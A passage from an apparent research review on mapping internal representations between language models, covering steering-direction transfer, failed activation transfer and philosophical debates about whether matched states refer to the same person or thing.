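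Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested the kind of direction used in the earlier work on Claude models, which makes a model more likely to output a particular word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they measured how the transferred directions affected about 2,500 other words. The effects correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own directions, and shuffling the words removed the correlation.

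The rotated directions also worked on images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one half of a picture of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, which accepts both text and images. Across tests of this kind, with several language models and pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL's output placed the new object in the altered half 92% of the time.

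These are the best results so far for carrying a specific concept between models, but the words are all lower-case dictionary words, so none is a proper name. Another of their experiments suggests that particular people or objects would be harder to carry over. They carried directions from language models into image classifiers that had not been trained on text. About two-thirds of the effect was shared with related classes. The intended class gained more than any related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

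### When transfer fails

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M while both models read the same question. The mapped states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones. Yet they didn't help the larger model to answer:

| What the larger model received | Answers containing the correct one |
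|---|---|
| Its own states only | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the mapped states added | 9.3% |
| Mapped states in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, after correcting their length | 0.8% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Putting the model's own states back in the same way left its score at 8.8%, so the procedure itself did not lower the score. The mapped states had an average length of 0.85 instead of about 69, but correcting this hardly helped.

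A high cosine similarity can be less informative than it seems. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that in some models almost any two words had a similarity near 1, because a single large activation at the first token dominated the average. Something similar could have happened with the Pythia states, but Zhang and Xin didn't test this.

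Their result is also limited in scope. The larger model could barely do the task on its own, and the smaller one may have contained no useful information for it. Chen and colleagues stitched Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M with an error only 27% above that of the larger model alone, so small Pythia models can use each other's states to some extent.

Cárdenas Piepereit's experiments illustrate that a state mapped from one model to another can match the right question without affecting what the receiving model writes. A trained network mapped states between three pairs of models and found the right question among 20 in 45% to 50% of cases. When he inserted the mapped states while the receiving model was writing, they moved its output towards the right question in only one pair, in 23% of trials. They had no effect in the two pairs where Mistral-7B was the receiver, although one of those pairs had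 the best matching score.

Kim and colleagues had more success when they replaced only the state at the last token, halfway through the receiving model. The receiving model then produced the same next token as it did with its own state in 72% to 88% of cases. So one model can continue from another's state, but good matching scores don't guarantee that it will.

### When two models share a procedure

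Two models might also process names by the same procedure even if researchers can't match their states one by one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test this without knowing the procedure. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

To approximate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then ask whether a model's states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If s is the number of times the variant is at least as similar, over n rounds, their score is

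1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models use the same procedure, the variant should win about half the time, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If they use different procedures, the variant should win every time, so s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on small transformers they built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others count duplicates. Transformers that sort in different ways had an average score of 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with those that count. The researchers then used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task in different ways. The average score between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

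Researchers could use this to decide whether to look for something like binding IDs in a second model. They can't use it to find a particular person there, because the procedure is the same for John and Mary as for any other names.

### Matching sentences is not matching entities

Nearly all the matching scores above are for whole texts. A sentence about Obama signing a health care law differs from other sentences in topic, grammar and length, so a map could match it to its counterpart without preserving any information specific to Obama. The words Murphy and Brostow used are closer to entities, but "elephant" refers to a kind of animal, not a particular elephant.

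No published study seems to have fitted a map between two language models and tested it on named individuals left out of the fitting. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) comes closest, testing whether a single model matches names written in different scripts. A probe on the model's states had balanced accuracies of 0.925 and 0.942 on entities it hadn't been trained on. A simple measure of how similar the two names look did slightly better on the same items, at 0.933 and 0.946. A map between two models could likewise succeed by matching spellings, unless the test includes names like "Rama IX" and "Bhumibol Adulyadej", which refer to the same king of Thailand.

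### What a fair test would need

A fair test would fit the map on some entities and evaluate it on others. It would also exclude people closely connected to the test entities from the fitting data, because Barack Obama would be an easy test for a map fitted on Michelle Obama and Joe Biden. The two models should be given different sentences about each person, so that the map can't succeed by matching the sentence.

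The candidates should include entities similar to the target. A map that preserves only what kind of thing an entity is will always pick the right one from 32 candidates of different kinds, but it will be right only about 3% of the time if the candidates are 32 US presidents. Researchers who match entries between databases already take this problem seriously, and *HELEA* (2026) is a benchmark built around candidates that are hard to tell apart.

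Namesakes test whether the map matches entities or only words. A's representation of Georgia the country should map to B's representation of the country, not of the US state. Different names for one entity test for the opposite error, treating one entity as two. A's representations of "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" should map to the same place in B, provided that both models know the names refer to the same club.

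The test also needs entities that only one model represents. Suppose A's training data include a senator elected after B's training ended. The map will still take A's representation of her to some point in B's representation space, and some other senator will be closest to it. Researchers need a rule for reporting no match, such as a minimum similarity, and should set it using entities outside the test. They should report how often the method gives a false match and how often it misses a real one.

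Finally, researchers could insert the mapped state into B at X in questions such as "Where was X born?" They should compare the answers with those from B's own state for Obama and from the mapped state for Biden. Questions about political party wouldn't help, since Obama and Biden are both Democrats.

Facts on which the models disagree would be especially informative. Suppose A has the wrong year for Obama's wedding and B has the right one. If B answers with its own year, the mapped state has probably given B access to what it already stores about Obama. If B answers with A's year, the state has carried over that year from A. Kim and colleagues saw something like the first result when they passed a state from Llama to Qwen partway through a sentence about which AI model was speaking. The combined system continued, "I am Qwen".

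## Does a match show that two models refer to the same thing?

A cross-model map may take model A's state for Obama to a state in model B that has similar neighbours and effects. This similarity may not show that both states are about the same man. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued over a version of this question in the 1990s, using networks with no more than ten hidden neurons, and their main arguments also apply to language models.

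### Meaning as position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept gets its content from its position in a space. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) describes one of his examples, a space of faces in which each dimension stands for a property such as nose width. Every face has a position in this space, and faces that look alike are close together. Two people never share all their beliefs, so Churchland hoped to replace sameness of meaning with similarity of position.

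Fodor and Lepore had objected in 1992 that this works only within a single space. If Ann's third dimension measures nose width and Bob's measures body weight, the point (2, 5, 1) represents different things for Ann and Bob. To compare their concepts, someone must first find out whether their dimensions mean the same thing, but the theory was supposed to avoid the problem of sameness of meaning.

Two people's spaces may also have different numbers of dimensions. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Nearness to Guadalajara is then a dimension in the first person's space but not in the second's. Fodor and Lepore argue that the theory gives no way to decide how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. Two language models with different training data would raise the same difficulty.

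### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) argued in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that two networks can be compared without knowing what their dimensions mean. They give both networks the same m inputs, measure the distance between every pair of resulting states in each network, and correlate the two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. Suppose the distances are 1 from red to yellow, 2.5 from yellow to blue and 3 from red to blue in one network, and 2, 5 and 6 in the other. The correlation is 1, even if the second network has more neurons.

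Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four formats, which they compare to species with different senses. Three formats encoded measurements of reflected light, and the fourth only numbered the samples in an order that grouped them by colour. The correlations were all above 0.87 between networks with the same format, above 0.8 between networks with different light-based formats, and somewhat lower between light-based networks and those using the fourth format.

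In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. The networks with only one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, those that received the light measurements had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other but only 0.23 with the measurements themselves, so they had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs. Their correlation with networks that received numbered samples was much lower, about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. In a longer paper in 2000, they compared the order of the distances instead of their sizes. According to Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), all the networks with at least three hidden neurons still matched well.

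This answers the objection about dimensions, because researchers can compare two spaces without interpreting their axes, even if the spaces have different numbers of axes. But the experiment had two advantages that a comparison of language models may lack. All the networks had learned to give the same five labels, which probably accounts for much of the similarity. The researchers also knew which colour sample had produced each state, so they already knew which states to compare.

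The second advantage matters more. Suppose each network packed each colour into a tight cluster and placed all five clusters equally far apart. The correlation would be nearly perfect whether someone paired one network's reds with the other's reds or with its blues. Only knowing which sample caused which state rules out the wrong pairing.

Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that the method can lead to wrong conclusions about how the systems work, which is another reason not to treat a high score as evidence of shared content.

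### What Fodor and Lepore could still object

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, whereas the dimensions in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are neurons. Fodor and Lepore saw no argument that a method for finding similar patterns of neural activity also finds similar contents.

The matching states in the two colour networks arguably refer to the same thing, because the same physical samples caused them. But this argument relies on causes, and Fodor and Lepore had a reply to that too. They asked why, if causal relations to red things can give a dimension its meaning, causal relations to dogs can't give the concept of a dog its meaning directly. Position would then have no part in fixing content. By 1998, in a passage that Shea quotes, Churchland held that a point's content depends on both its position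 relative to other points and its causal relations to the environment.

Shea explains how distances and samples could play different roles in representation. The distances between a network's states determine how they cluster, and each cluster is one vehicle of representation. What a cluster represents depends on a property shared by the samples that activate it. This property must also distinguish them from samples in other clusters and be relevant to the network's task. This seems to be the best reply to Fodor and Lepore, but it means that matching distances aren't enough to show that two networks represent the same thing. The networks could have the same arrangement of clusters but represent different things because different samples activate them.

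Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity is the wrong relation for a theory of meaning, and this objection is especially strong for names. They suggest that if the theory replaces sameness with similarity throughout, "Nixon" would have to stand for a range of people who resemble Nixon. Someone who plans to marry a twin usually cares which twin it is, however alike the two are. Likewise, the state in model B most similar to model A's state for Obama could represent someone else.

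### Finding the match from relations alone

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) proposed correspondence as a relation weaker than identity but stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond if another of John's concepts fits Joan's better. They also dropped the assumption that someone already knows which states to compare, as vec2vec later did for embedding models.

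Their program, ABSURDIST, receives only the distances between concepts within each of two systems. It keeps a strength C between 0 and 1 for every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other. The support for pairing q with x is

R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q,r) − D(x,y)|) C(r,y) / (min(m, n) − 1)

The sum runs over all other pairings of a concept r with a concept y, D is a distance, and m and n are the sizes of the two systems. If q is at distance 7 from r and x is at distance 7 from y, the exponential is 1. If x is at distance 9 from y instead, the exponential is about 0.14. Each term counts for more when r and y already look like a good match. Rival pairings that involve q or x reduce the strength, which pushes the program towards matching each concept with at most one other.

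To test it, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random on a plane, copied them, and shifted the copies slightly. With 0.3% noise, the program matched every point correctly in fewer than half of runs with three points, 74% with five, and 92% with fifteen. Larger systems allow more wrong pairings, but each point also has more relations that distinguish it from the others. The program usually found either all of the correct pairings or none.

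The noise in these tests was very small, and the second system was always a copy of the first. When the noise doubled to 0.6%, the program matched all fifteen points in only 17% of runs. That is still far above chance, but two separately trained models probably differ by much more than 0.6%.

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, built one set of concept vectors from web text, one from objects that appear together in photographs, and one from sounds that occur together in audio clips. For a proposed matching of two sets, they correlated the similarities between concepts in one set with the corresponding similarities in the other. They sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy to test whether more accurate matchings had higher correlations.

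With 10 concepts from text and photographs, accuracy and this score were only weakly correlated (0.16). The correlation rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts and 0.98 with 300. Adding a third source of data also helped when there were few concepts. Roads and Love measured this on a scale from 0, where every wrong matching scores higher than the right one, to 1, where none does. For 10 concepts, the average was 0.50 with two sources and 0.61 with three.

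These results show that the information needed for a match is there, but Roads and Love didn't search for the best matching. Individual errors can also be hard to detect. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the score by an average of 1.31%, but swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by only 0.16%. All of their concepts had one-word labels, and most were presumably kinds of thing rather than particular people or objects. Two people of the same kind, such as two senators, might be even harder to tell apart than two fruits.

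### When is there only one match?

Suppose each of two models represents the same four people, and the distances between them are exactly the same in both models. There are 24 ways to pair the four states in one model with the four in the other. How many of these preserve every distance depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement of the four states | Matchings that preserve every distance |
|---|---|
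| All six distances different | 1 |
| Kite | 2 |
| Rectangle | 4 |
| Square | 8 |
| All six distances equal | 24 |

If all six distances are different, each pair of people can match only the pair with the same distance. Ann is the only person in both the Ann–Bob and Ann–Carol pairs, so her match is fixed. Everyone else's match is fixed in the same way.

Now suppose models A and B both place Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan at the corners of a square, in that order. A's Ann can match any of B's four corners. Carol must then match the opposite corner, Bob can match either of the remaining two, and Dan gets the last one. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 matchings with a perfect score, and only one of them pairs every person with themselves. If we learned from another source that A's Ann is B's Ann, two matchings would remain, and learning the same about Bob would leave one.

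Two states can be distinguishable even if they have the same set of distances to other states. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's examples, two of five points both have distances of 187, 278, 333 and 400 to the other four. Their program still matched them correctly every time, because the same distances connect them to different neighbours, which can be told apart. A match is ambiguous only if the points can be rearranged without changing the overall pattern of distances.

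An exact symmetry is unlikely in a language model with thousands of dimensions, but a near symmetry is much more likely, especially for obscure people. If a model's training data mentions two town councillors only in sentences with the same wording, the model's states for them may have almost the same distances to everything else. Small differences between models could then determine whether a match pairs the councillors correctly or swaps them.

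Even a unique match pairs one model's states with another model's states, not with people. As in the permutation argument, we could suppose that every state in both models refers instead to the next person on a list, and no distance in either model would change. Goldstone and Rogosky accept a similar limit on their program, which can match Joan's concept of a mushroom to John's but can't determine what in the world either concept is about.

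### The same text about different people

The clearest case of a match without a shared referent comes from a thought experiment Hilary Putnam published in 1973. As Goldstone and Rogosky describe it, another planet is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on the other planet both think "water is wet". Putnam argued that they mean different things, because one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

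The same can happen with a name. Suppose an engineer on Earth named Maria Lund designed a harbour and wrote a memoir. On the other planet, a different woman with the same name did the same things, and reporters there wrote exactly the same articles. People on each planet train a model on their own planet's articles, using the same design and random starting point. The two models end up with identical weights, so every state matches perfectly, and transplanting a state from one model to the other changes nothing.

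Externalists hold that what a state refers to depends partly on things outside the system. On causal-historical theories, which are one kind of externalism, the first model's state refers to the woman on Earth because the articles that shaped it were about her, and the second model's state refers to the other woman. The two models therefore refer to different people even though they match in every respect, so no measurement of the models could reveal the difference in reference.

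An internalist holds that a state's content depends only on what is inside the system, so the two states must have the same content. The internalist can still say that the models share a concept that picks out a different woman on each planet. Similarly, two people who each think "I am hungry" have the same thought in one sense, although each is thinking about themselves. On this reading, a perfect match shows that the two states have the same content, but they can still refer to different people.

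For a less extreme case, suppose two branches of a company, one of them in Leeds, each train a copy of the same model on their own emails. Each branch has its own manager named J. Lee, who appears in the emails only in a standard notice about booking rooms. The two copies' states for "J. Lee" would probably match very well. But if the Leeds copy planned to cancel J. Lee's bookings, the plan would affect only the Leeds manager.

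### One person under two names

A failed match is also weak evidence that two referents are different. Suppose Ruth Hale, a nurse in Leeds, secretly writes crime novels as C. Marlow. Model A's training text includes local news about Hale but nothing about Marlow, while model B's includes reviews of Marlow's novels but nothing about Hale. A's state for Hale would probably be near its states for other nurses, and B's state for Marlow near its states for other novelists. A map from A's states to B's might pair Hale with a different nurse, or there might be no good match for her.

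An externalist who relies on causal history would say that both states refer to the same woman, because the news reports and the reviews both trace back to her. The distance between the states reflects differences in what the models have learned about her. Neither model is wrong, and each could correctly answer questions about her under the name it learned.

An internalist would say that the models have different concepts, or in Frege's terms different senses. If descriptions determine what those concepts refer to, the internalist can still agree that both refer to Hale, because she fits both "the nurse on the local news" and "the author of these novels". But the internalist denies that the models represent her in the same way, and the failed match supports this denial.

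The same thing can happen within one model. If it learns the names "Ruth Hale" and "C. Marlow" from texts that never connect them, its states for the two names may be far apart, although both names refer to the same woman.

### What has to be added to a match

*Connecting concepts to the world and each other* (Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky, 2005) describes two kinds of information for matching concepts across minds: the relations between concepts within each mind, and the concepts' external grounding. The earlier simulations suggest that the two work well together. With fifteen points and 0.6% noise, ABSURDIST paired 31% of the points correctly. Giving it one correct pair at the start would have raised this to at most 35.6% if it had helped only with that pair. The actual improvement was far larger, because each correct pair makes others easier to find.

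External information can improve a match without showing that the referents are the same. Goldstone and Rogosky count a shared label as external information, and researchers who fit a map between language models often start from states for the same words. Using the state for "John Smith" in both models as an anchor assumes that the name refers to the same man in both. If the models learned about different men, the anchor is wrong, but the map may still fit well.

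On a causal theory, the missing evidence is about the sources of each state. Suppose 1,000 documents shaped A's state for John Smith, 1,200 shaped B's, and 800 shaped both. If all 800 are about the architect, at least 80% of the documents that shaped A's state and two thirds of those that shaped B's are about him. If we simply count documents, both states refer to him, even if all the others are about the surgeon. If only 300 documents shaped both states, these minimums fall to 30% and 25%, and the surgeon could be the main source of either state or both.

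Two models could learn about Obama from different newspapers and still refer to the same man, provided that both sets of articles trace back to him. To confirm this, someone has to read the articles and check dates, photographs or public records. Shared wording doesn't guarantee that two models refer to the same person, since the articles about the two Maria Lunds are identical but describe different people.

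Researchers also have to show that the documents shaped the state. With small models, they could test this by retraining without those documents. Retraining is expensive for large models, and outsiders often don't know what is in the training data. In those cases, a match can support the conclusion that two models refer to the same thing only with an assumption about where their information came from.

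### Using one model's labels for another

This assumption is reasonable for famous people and places. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of public text, and text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is rarely about anything else with that name. If a map takes A's state for the bridge to a state in B that has the same effects, researchers can use the same label in both models and, in practice, ignore the possibility of another planet with its own Golden Gate Bridge.

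The assumption is much weaker for people who appear mainly in private data, such as employees, patients or customers. A match between two companies' models, A and B, might justify only a label like "the state in B that plays the same role as the J. Lee state in A". Anyone using the label to monitor B would need to check B's sources before deciding which J. Lee it refers to.

When someone appears only in a prompt, the prompt is the relevant source. Two models given the same email about Alice share a source for their states about her. A match between their binding IDs alone would show much less, because those IDs don't encode who the person is.

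Labels can also be lost when one model makes a distinction that the other doesn't. Suppose A has separate states for Ruth Hale and C. Marlow, while B has learned that they are the same woman and has one state for her. Both of A's labels are true of B's state, but a method that allows each state only one match, as ABSURDIST tends to, would transfer only one of them. Someone monitoring B for plans about Marlow might then miss a plan that involves the state labelled "Hale".

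The reverse case is more serious. If model A has separate states for the architect and the surgeon, but model B has one state that mixes them, the map may still label B's state "John Smith, architect". Before relying on that label, researchers should test whether B's state also gives access to facts about the surgeon. If it does, the state may have no single referent, and the label would hide that.
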